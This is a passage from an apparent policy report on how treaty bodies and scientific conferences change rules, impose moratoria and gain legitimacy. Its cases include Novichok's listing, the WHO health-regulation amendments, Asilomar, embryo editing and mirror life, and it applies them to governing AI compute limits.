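A party that dislikes an adjustment can escape it only by leaving the whole protocol, which takes a year's notice and would expose it to the trade restrictions on outsiders. Governments accept this partly because the power is narrow. A meeting can change how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when, and it can correct the figure for how much damage the chemical does. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, so the parties needed ratifications for their 2016 decision to control hydrofluorocarbons, the coolants that had replaced many of the earlier ones.

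### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, and the parties used it to add Novichok nerve agents to its lists of chemicals. The Soviet Union developed these poisons during the Cold War. In March 2018, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England.

The convention already banned this, because it covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The convention's lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check, as the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) explains. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules, and no Novichok was on it.

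Under Article XV, any party can send a proposed change to the Director-General of the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that implements the convention. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States did so in October 2018. The Director-General has 60 days to assess the proposal's consequences. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The Council recommended adopting the three countries' proposal in January 2019.

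All parties then had 90 days to object. If none had, the change would have passed without a meeting of the full conference. Russia objected. That would have ended the proposal in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. Under Article XV, the objection only moved the decision to the next annual conference, where two thirds of the votes would be enough if consensus failed.

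Russia had by then proposed listing other chemicals. It changed its position on the Western proposal once other states had accepted its alternative, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, which added Novichoks and a group of nerve agents called carbamates to Schedule 1, as Costanzi Research, a chemist's website, reports. The agreement was surprising after the contested votes on Syria. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes it as an important case of cooperation.

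The Director-General reminded delegates that no state would need to ratify the changes (OPCW, 2019). The official notice went out on 10 December 2019, and the new lists became binding on every party 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. A state that still disagreed could only leave the convention. Before that date, the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained what governments would have to declare.

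If nobody objects, the three main periods total 360 days (90 + 90 + 180). The Novichok proposal took about twenty months. The procedure covers the lists of chemicals and other administrative or technical matters in the annexes. Changing the convention's main duties requires an ordinary amendment, which a single vote against can defeat.

### Opting out of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations govern how countries detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. They have 197 parties and use an opt-out rule from Article 22 of the WHO's constitution. Once the Health Assembly adopts an amendment, the amendment binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline.

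The latest amendments followed this timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | The Health Assembly adopts the amendments by consensus |
| 19 September 2024 | The WHO's Director-General formally notifies the parties |
| 19 July 2025 | The ten months for rejections and reservations end |
| 19 September 2025 | The amendments take effect for most parties |

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. A government that needs more time to change its own laws can get up to another year by declaring this before the deadline. A government can also reject only part of an amendment, which counts as a reservation. Other parties have three months to object. If a third of them do and the government does not withdraw the reservation, the World Health Assembly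 can vote on whether it is compatible with the regulations' purpose.

Britain spent the ten months reviewing the amendments domestically and then accepted all of them, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament. Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first. Germany's constitution requires legislation before such a change can bind the country, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* explains. A government in this position can reject the change to gain time and withdraw the rejection later, as Germany has since done.

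Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons for rejecting the amendments. The Trump administration said the amendments violated American sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*. In response to such fears, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, said the amendments give the WHO no new powers (South Centre, 2025). The United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had not rejected them by the July deadline.

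When parties repeatedly opt out of amendments, they can end up bound by different versions of the same rules. In 2022 the Assembly had cut the time for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten, and the time before they enter into force from two years to one. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected this change, so they kept the old timetable. *Update from the World Health Organization*, by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, later listed 184 parties under the newest text, nine under the 2022 version and four under the version before that. If the Director-General had declared a pandemic emergency at that point, the new alert level would have had no legal force for thirteen countries.

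Even so, more than 90% of parties had accepted new obligations within sixteen months of adoption. The same organisation's Pandemic Agreement was still not open for signature eighteen months after it was adopted. Opt-out rules work well for disease reporting because each additional country that reports outbreaks promptly helps the others. They would work much less well for a ban on a technology that only five countries can build, because those five have the strongest reasons to reject the ban.

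### When a decision settles what a treaty means

The conference of the parties (COP) to a treaty can also create obligations through decisions that do not look like new law. Sometimes the treaty authorises this. For example, the Paris Agreement requires governments to supply certain information with their climate plans, in accordance with the COP's decisions. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) cited this as an example of binding decisions in its 2025 climate opinion.

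A COP decision can also become binding in a less obvious way, by counting as the parties' agreement on what their treaty means under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This happens without a waiting period or notice, and a government may learn of the effect years later from a court.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, concluded in 2018 that the test is "agreement in substance", whatever the form or procedure. A decision by consensus can therefore qualify, but the parties must be aware of the interpretation and accept it, according to the commission's commentary.

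In 2014, the ICJ rejected an attempt to use this rule. The 1946 whaling convention lets members kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan relied on that clause to hunt whales in the Antarctic. Australia sued, relying partly on resolutions in which the International Whaling Commission, the members' regular meeting, had urged members to study whales without killing them. In a passage that Filho reproduces in conference slides, the Court answered that many of these resolutions had passed without the support of all members, and in particular without Japan's. The resolutions were therefore not an agreement about the convention's meaning.

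Judge Christopher Greenwood made the same point in a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2014). He noted that the commission can adopt a recommendation by simple majority, and that a recommendation helps to interpret the treaty only as far as it establishes that the parties agree. Japan lost the case on other grounds, because its hunt broke three provisions of the Schedule, the convention's binding rules on whaling, according to the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

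In the climate opinion of July 2025, the Court reached the opposite result. Under the Paris Agreement, states aim to hold global warming well below 2°C while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court concluded from later decisions by the parties that 1.5°C had become their "agreed primary temperature goal". In Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao point out that the Court never explained when a decision expresses agreement in substance. They also cite the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys, who objected that the Court had turned an effort into a goal. The line between interpreting a treaty and amending it is hard to draw, and an amendment would have needed ratification.

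The two cases are consistent, because Japan had refused to support the whaling resolutions, while the climate decisions passed by consensus. Oddly, this means that a state that forces a vote and loses has good evidence that it never agreed, but a court may treat a state's silence as agreement even if it kept quiet to let the meeting finish.

A government can best protect itself by stating its own reading of the text on the record when the meeting adopts it. Bolivia objected aloud at Cancún in 2010 before the chair overruled it, so it could presumably argue that it never agreed. Even then, the outcome is uncertain, because the Institute of International Law holds that the legal effects of COP decisions can be identified only case by case.

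The climate opinion also gave COP decisions some indirect weight. They can help show what customary law requires and how much care a state must take to prevent harm. A state that cooperates in good faith should also take the COP's guidance into account. This does not oblige states to obey every decision, but it makes ignoring one riskier.

### The dispute over consent

In her 2002 article "COPing with Consent", Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, questioned how well modern environmental treaties fit the traditional view that a state has only the treaty obligations it has agreed to. Conferences of the parties (COPs) were continually developing rules that governments followed without ratifying them. Brunnée thought consent still mattered, and noted that states guarded it closely. But in her view, rules also gain force when the parties take part in making them, give one another reasons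 and come to share an understanding of what the treaty requires.

Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers?*, similarly concluded that decisions COPs adopt by consensus can influence in many ways what the parties have to do under the treaty, even when those decisions create no formal duty.

Critics reply that a shared understanding is a poor substitute for a decision to be bound. In the Columbia Law School article, Rioseco and Rao think the climate opinion makes this problem worse. Governments sometimes let a decision pass only to keep the rest of the negotiations moving, and note their objections during or after its adoption. If a court later treats the decision as an agreement, those governments may have an obligation they never fully endorsed. Small delegations are at a further disadvantage in the negotiations. Another objection is that national parliaments seldom vote on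 what a COP decides, whereas Germany's parliament voted on the health amendments.

Defenders can answer that states consented in advance. A government that ratified the Montreal Protocol accepted Article 2(9) and could see from it what a meeting might change. This argument works well for adjustments and for the chemical weapons lists, where the treaties specify the subject, the procedure and the required majority. It works less well for the 1.5°C goal, because a parliament that approved the Paris Agreement in 2016 could not easily have foreseen that later COP decisions would change the relative weight of its two temperature figures.

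The uncertainty may also make future decisions weaker. The climate treaties' governing bodies have adopted more than 900 decisions, and a lawyer might now quote any of them as an agreement on what a treaty means. Lima expects states to dispute whether particular phrases, especially on finance and technology transfer, have legal effect or are only political. Rioseco and Rao suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that a COP might start adding a disclaimer to its decisions. If governments fear that every sentence could have legal effect, they will agree to fewer and vaguer sentences.

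### Rules for a technology that changes every few months

None of these routes is fast by the standards of a technology such as advanced AI.

| Route | Time from proposal to legal effect | Whom it binds | How a state escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty or amendment | Usually years | States that ratify | By not ratifying |
| Ozone adjustment | About a year | All parties | By leaving the protocol |
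| Change to the chemical weapons lists | About a year, or longer if a party objects | All parties | By leaving the convention |
| Amendment to the health regulations | At least 16 months, including four months' notice before the Assembly | All parties that do not reject it | By rejecting it within ten months |
| COP decision on a treaty's meaning | Immediate, but uncertain until a court rules | Potentially all parties | By objecting when the COP adopts it |

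Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every *h* months. If it takes *T* months to change the limit, the amount needed for that ability will meanwhile have fallen by a factor of

2^(*T*/*h*)

With a halving time of *h* = 8 months, a procedure that takes twelve months produces a limit that is 2.8 times too loose on the day it takes effect. If the procedure takes twenty months, as the Novichok listing did, the limit is 5.7 times too loose. After a four-year wait for ratifications, it is 64 times too loose. The halving time is an assumption, but a slow procedure falls behind in this way at any steady rate of progress.

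A conference could avoid much of the delay by adopting a timetable of falling limits instead of a single number. The Montreal Protocol lowers its limits on dates fixed years ahead, so the parties only need to meet when they want to change the pace. An AI limit could likewise fall automatically every few months, with the conference correcting the rate once a year. This would work if progress were fairly predictable, but a sudden breakthrough would still leave the limit far too high.

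A broad prohibition covers unforeseen threats better than a list does. Novichok was illegal as a weapon before anyone listed it, because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A broad prohibition is harder to write for a technology that is dangerous even when its makers mean well, since a ban based on purpose would not cover it. The treaty would have to define the danger by its effects, and laboratories may disagree about those effects until it is too late to prevent harm.

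A treaty can also give a smaller body power to act immediately. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, the UN's drug commission can place a new substance under provisional control while the WHO is still assessing it. A technical body for AI or engineered organisms could similarly impose temporary limits, which would lapse unless the conference confirmed them within a year. Loosening a limit could require the conference's approval before it took effect, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to repair than a mistaken release.

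The opt-out rule would suit duties to report accidents or share safety tests, because it does limited damage if a few states opt out. Interpretive decisions could settle whether an existing treaty covers something new, such as whether the Biological Weapons Convention covers a mirror organism built as a weapon. Ratification is still the right way to adopt the main prohibitions and any right of inspection, because governments will need support at home to carry them out for decades.

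The hardest part would be persuading the states that have the technology to let others change their limits. They are more likely to agree if the size of each change is restricted. For example, a government that would never let two thirds of the parties set its limit freely might let them lower it by at most a tenth each year.

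## Moratoria and other decisions that fall short of law

A conference can slow a technology down without creating any legal duty. It usually does so with a moratorium, an agreement to hold off on an activity for a time, often until researchers understand the risks better. No court can enforce a voluntary moratorium, so its effect depends on people who already have some power over the work. Funders can refuse grants, journals can refuse papers, and ministries can cite the moratorium when they turn down permits. Researchers who ignore it may lose their colleagues' respect and then their jobs. Legislators may later write the moratorium into law.

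### Geoengineering under the biodiversity treaty

The Convention on Biological Diversity is a 1992 treaty with 196 parties, which do not include the United States. In October 2010 its tenth COP, in Nagoya, Japan, adopted decision X/33. Paragraph 8(w) calls on governments to ensure that no "climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place". Its terms are fairly detailed:

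- The restriction applies in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms" for geoengineering.
- It lasts until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks.
- It exempts "small scale scientific research studies" in "a controlled setting". Researchers must need specific data and must thoroughly assess the possible environmental effects beforehand. The studies must also respect the convention's Article 3, under which states must not damage the environment outside their borders.
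- A footnote covers any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or removes carbon from the air on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. It leaves out the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before the gas reaches the atmosphere.

The parties never defined "small scale" or "controlled setting", and they didn't specify a vote or other procedure for ending the restriction, whereas Weitzman's plan for a geoengineering assembly does. The paragraph is also weaker than it looks, because its introductory sentence only "invites" governments to "consider" the guidance, "according to national circumstances and priorities".

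People therefore describe the decision in different ways. The campaign coalition HOME Alliance (2026) calls it a "de facto moratorium on all climate geoengineering approaches". Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes a precautionary approach that "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. Hassan's description is closer to the decision's text.

Third World Network, an advocacy group, counts four decisions in which the parties established or reaffirmed the moratorium, beginning with one on ocean fertilisation in 2008, and notes that Pacific island states proposed reaffirming all of them. The COP in Cali, Colombia, reaffirmed the moratorium in 2024. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reports that the final plenary dropped a paragraph expressing deep concern about "uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments" after Saudi Arabia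 alone objected. Because the parties decide by consensus, a single island state could likewise stop the others from lifting the moratorium.

The next COP met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that it agreed all its major texts. It seems to have left the geoengineering moratorium unchanged. A week later, HOME Alliance was still calling on governments to uphold the moratorium and apply it to using the sea to remove carbon dioxide. Governments postponed the safeguards against harm from climate projects that environmental groups had wanted the COP to adopt, according to Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026).

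The moratorium has had some practical effect. In January 2023 the Mexican government cited it when announcing a ban on solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had launched balloons in Mexico that carried sulphur dioxide. The company continued to launch balloons in the United States.

Opposition to geoengineering has stopped work that the moratorium probably allowed. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a Harvard balloon flight from Kiruna after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected. The flight would only have tested equipment and would not have released particles. Other research has continued under the exception for small studies. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor tests.

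In November 2026 the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* reported researchers' conclusion that international law weighs against solar geoengineering. Supporters of research would reply that precaution can favor the technology if warming itself becomes dangerous enough. The climate COP in Antalya closed that month without agreeing on its main decision, and such failures make the reply more persuasive.

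### Ocean fertilisation and the London Protocol

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. After companies proposed selling carbon credits for it, the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed in 2008 that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had called for similar restraint a few months earlier.

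Germany soon had to apply these decisions. In January 2009, its research ministry halted an Indian-German experiment when a ship carrying iron was already on its way to the Southern Ocean. The ministry let the scientists proceed after independent reviews found the plan safe and lawful. Although the decisions were not binding, they delayed the experiment and led to the reviews.

In 2012 a company working with a village in the Haida Gwaii islands spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds off western Canada, hoping to restore salmon and sell carbon credits. Satellite images showed a large plankton bloom. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the next year.

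The London Protocol's parties then tried to turn the restraint into law. On 18 October 2013 they adopted an amendment proposed by Australia, Nigeria and South Korea. It would forbid placing matter in the sea for any marine geoengineering activity on a new list, unless the list allows permits for that activity. The only entry is ocean fertilisation, for which a government could issue a permit only after assessing the project as legitimate scientific research. The parties can add other methods to the list later.

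The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the protocol's parties, or about 36 states. By 2024 six had accepted it: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. At that rate it would enter into force around 2079. The 2008 resolution remains the working rule. In 2023 the parties extended the same approach to four other methods, including brightening clouds over the sea, saying that activities other than legitimate research should wait. It is hard to know how much credit the resolutions deserve, because commercial interest in ocean fertilisation had mostly faded by 2013, partly because experiments gave weak evidence that the carbon stayed in the deep sea.

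### Asilomar and the power of grants

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research before governments regulated it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned an experiment that could have put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but he dropped that step after colleagues warned that the bacterium might spread the DNA to people.

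In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, to consider drawing up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Nobody has found a laboratory that broke the pause.

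About 140 people came to that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were molecular biologists, from the United States and more than a dozen other countries, including the Soviet Union. A few lawyers spoke, and journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

On the last day, the participants agreed by a large majority to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the participants agreed that nobody should yet attempt some of them, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

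In June 1976 the NIH made a revised version of the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants. A university that broke the rules risked losing its federal money, and local committees checked the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost several grants and had to step down as head of his division. The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them. The NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

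The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but left out the most dangerous user of the technology. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods. The public had no real say either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a panel of residents had reviewed them.

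### The genome editing summits

CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, raised one of the questions that Asilomar had avoided, whether to edit human embryos. Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting person, who can pass the change on to children. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organising committee, led by David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, declared it "irresponsible" to create edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

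Less than three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. The 2015 statement had failed to stop him for several reasons. The committee had not said who would decide that society had reached a consensus, and when the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, He took this as support. China's 2003 guidelines forbade implanting edited embryos but carried little punishment. The work was also easy to hide. A court later found that He's team had forged ethics documents, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not tell any authority, partly because it was unclear whom to tell.

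The most important factor was probably that He Jiankui expected to gain by going ahead. He wanted to be first, and seems to have expected fame and eventual acceptance. The announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, where the organisers condemned the work. His university dismissed him, no journal published the main paper, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

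The statement had more influence after the breach than before it. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for countries to stop all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plans premature. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that the practice "remains unacceptable at this time". Nobody is known to have repeated the breach, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research towards the same practice.

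### Mirror life

Mirror life may be the best current test of a voluntary halt, because the warning came before anyone could build a mirror organism. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

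In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could be catastrophic. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of several who had earlier hoped to build a mirror cell. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning, which set out this chain of reasoning:

1. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes cut up germs' proteins so that other immune cells can inspect the pieces. Both processes often fail with mirror molecules, so an infection might spread through the body with little resistance.
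2. The same weakness exists in other animals and in plants, so a mirror bacterium might infect many species.
3. Viruses and many predators that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect or digest it.
4. It could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, such as glycerol, and then spread and evolve beyond anyone's control.

Nobody can test the whole chain of events without making a mirror bacterium. Experiments support the claim that mirror proteins provoke weaker immune responses, but the evidence about whether mirror bacteria could survive in soil or sea is more indirect. A mirror bacterium could not use many of the sugars and amino acids that its competitors eat, so it might starve. The scientists thought that some strains could find enough food and that relying on starvation was too risky.

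They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders announce they would not pay for such work. They did not want to stop research on mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the French national research centre's *CNRS Le journal*, notes that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue.

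In February 2025, scientists discussed mirror life at a conference at Asilomar marking fifty years since the 1975 conference there. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a meeting on the risks in June, and in September researchers in Manchester debated which steps leading up to mirror cells to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which advises the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Governments don't have to follow the committee's advice, but research ministries can cite it as an official source.

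Funders have more direct power, since a mirror cell would take years and a lot of money to build. The US National Science Foundation supported early work towards one in 2019, before the danger was widely understood. Private foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since helped pay for discussions about the risk. Public funders could copy the NIH and make every biology grant conditional on the recipient's institution doing no work towards a mirror organism. This would still not stop a rich private backer or a military programme.

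John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who signed the warning, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes him but adds that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might think. The difficulty is deciding how far short of a finished organism researchers should stop.

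Much of the argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has already made mirror versions of large enzymes and is working towards a mirror ribosome, which could produce mirror proteins much more cheaply than chemists can. A mirror ribosome would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Zhu distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror organisms and thinks that stopping work on the molecules would give up useful science because of a distant danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas has gone further, comparing a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

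Ellington's comparison is weak in one respect, because society can recover from cybercrime but might not recover from an organism that spreads through soil and sea. Zhu's objection is harder to answer, because a ribosome in a test tube cannot reproduce, and a halt would deprive chemists who want mirror drugs of a valuable tool. But if researchers publish a working mirror ribosome, far more groups could attempt the remaining steps toward a mirror organism, and a halt that begins only then would have to restrain all of them. It seems sensible to keep making mirror proteins by chemical means, which already works for small ones, and to delay the ribosome until governments have some way to control the later steps.

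No mirror organism existed by late 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, says scientists might be able to develop one in the next ten to thirty years and describes policy discussions as still emerging. Some of the scientists who fear the worst are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). No treaty deals with mirror life by name. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs meant as weapons, but the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium would not intend any harm.

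Governments could take up mirror organisms under the biodiversity convention, which has a process for examining synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and biological parts. But that process has weakened and is a long way from producing a ban. Its regular scan for new developments began in 2022, and Sirinathsinghji and Lim complained in *COP16* (2024) that the 2024 COP did not explicitly continue it. Work on assessment continued on a smaller scale. Governments "inched forward" on how to assess new applications at preparatory meetings in Nairobi in July and August 2026, according to Sirinathsinghji and Lim's *CBD* (2026). The Yerevan COP then adopted a decision on synthetic biology along with nearly fifty others, according to *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026).

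### Why some pauses hold

A simple calculation helps in comparing these cases. Let *v* be what a laboratory, company or government expects to gain by going ahead, *d* the chance that others find out, and *S* what it would lose if they did. Leaving conscience aside, it holds back if

*v* ≤ *dS*

If going ahead is worth 10 (*v*) and the chance of discovery is one half (*d*), the penalty (*S*) must be at least 20 to deter a researcher. A moratorium can work by keeping *v* low, for instance by assuring researchers that their rivals are waiting too, or by raising *d* or *S*.

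A pause is also more likely to fail when more actors are able to break it, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each laboratory independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the pause, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten laboratories and 63% with a thousand.

| Case | Who could go ahead | Cost of holding back | Visibility of a breach | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
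| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Dozens of laboratories, soon many more | Months of delay, shared with rivals | Fairly high in a small field | Colleagues' disapproval, then loss of grants | No known breach of the pause |
| Ocean fertilisation | Anyone with a ship and iron | Low, as the benefits were doubtful | High for large blooms | National law | One large breach |
| Solar geoengineering | Many governments, and small firms for tests | Low so far, but rising with the temperature | High for large-scale spraying, low for a balloon | Permits for firms, very little against states | Small releases, no large-scale use |
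| Edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Low for most patients, high for an ambitious scientist | Low until someone talks | Weak in 2018, prison in China now | Three known children |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Low while mirror drugs remain available | Probably low in a laboratory | Mainly loss of grants | No organism exists |

How much people give up by holding back seems to explain the most about whether they comply. The 1974 pause asked for a short delay in a few experiments, and researchers had plenty of other work to do. He Jiankui broke a rule that most of his colleagues found easy to keep, because he expected to gain much more from breaking it than they did. The moratorium on solar geoengineering is a weak success, since no government has yet wanted large-scale spraying badly enough to challenge it.

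The pause before Asilomar held without formal sanctions, but the scientists who called for it were leaders in a small field whose members reviewed one another's grants and papers. Once the technique had spread to many more laboratories, personal acquaintance was no longer enough, and the NIH enforced compliance by making it a condition of funding. In Shenzhen, the heavy penalties came only after the children were born. They may deter other scientists from editing babies, but penalties imposed after the release of a mirror bacterium would be too late to help.

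Detecting an activity does little by itself to stop it. Satellites showed the iron fertilization off Haida Gwaii, and other countries could see a state spraying the stratosphere, but that state could carry on if it expected no penalty. In these five cases, the number of capable actors is also a poor guide to whether restraint will hold. Hundreds of groups could edit embryos, but only one is known to have done so for a birth, because nearly all the others had reasons not to. The number of capable groups would matter more if the incentive to go ahead grew.

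Five cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly, and it is easier to judge a sacrifice small after people have made it. Stopping work on mirror life would mean giving up about as little now as it ever will, because no company sells a product that needs a mirror cell and no career depends on finishing one. That could change once a mirror ribosome works, so it would be easiest for funders to attach penalties to their grants before then.

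## What makes a conference's decision legitimate

A decision is legitimate when its standing gives states and people reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Conferences of governments rely on legitimacy because few of them can force a state to do anything. Similarly, nobody could punish biologists for breaking the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, but they kept to it, partly because they respected the people who had asked for it.

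### Deserved and perceived legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and setting penalties for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. People can be wrong about this, for example by trusting a conference that hid evidence of a danger or by losing trust in a careful one because of false rumours.

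Whether people consider a decision legitimate also depends on who they are. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that the standards for legitimacy come from the communities that have to accept an institution's authority and from the wider norms of their time. Diplomats may judge a meeting by whether it followed its rules, and scientists by whether it got the facts right.

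A legitimate institution gives people a "content-independent" reason to comply, meaning one that holds whatever they think of the particular rule. Suppose a government believes an international limit on computing power for AI is slightly too strict. If it regards the body that set the limit as legitimate, it complies and argues for a change at the next meeting.

Buchanan and Keohane set the standard for legitimacy lower than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions, so supporting only perfectly just ones would be self-defeating. Legitimacy also differs from self-interest, which can change with the circumstances. In Maggi and Morelli's model of voting, an outvoted government complies only while future cooperation is worth more to it than defying the vote. Believing that the decision deserves respect could lead a government to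 comply when the choice is close, but it would almost certainly not have persuaded Stalin to give up the atomic bomb.

### State consent and its critics

The traditional view is that an international rule is legitimate if the states it binds have consented to it. In *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), the lawyer Daniel Bodansky observed that people had rarely disputed the legitimacy of environmental law because its rules mostly bound only states that had accepted them. He expected this to change as treaty bodies gained the power to decide without each state's agreement.

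Consent has advantages as a test. Anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty, and Tuvalu's refusal counts as much as China's. The test also limits what officials can do at a meeting their parliaments do not attend. Fitzmaurice cites the legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski, who argues that the COP of the tobacco convention cannot create binding duties, because the treaty gives it no explicit power to do so and a general clause cannot replace the consent of states that voted no.

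Buchanan and Keohane think state consent is neither sufficient nor necessary for legitimacy. A government that tyrannises its people is not legitimate, so its signature does not make a treaty more legitimate. A poor democracy may sign because staying out would ruin its trade, in which case its consent is hardly free. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto over institutions that protect people.

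The law professor Andrew Guzman made a more practical case in *Against Consent* (2012). If every state must agree, only changes that leave every state better off can pass, however much the others would gain. Suppose a treaty would leave 190 states better off by 10 each and three others worse off by 20 each. The world would gain 1,840, but any of the three could block the treaty. The winners could compensate the losers with a little over 60 in total, or about 0.32 from each winner. But they would argue about who should pay, and the three would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

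The usual defense of requiring states' consent is that powerful states would otherwise decide for everyone else. Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) gives this defense some support. Krisch found little growth in majority voting by bodies open to all states. Governments that worked around the need for consent had more often turned to informal groups and to action by a few powerful states.

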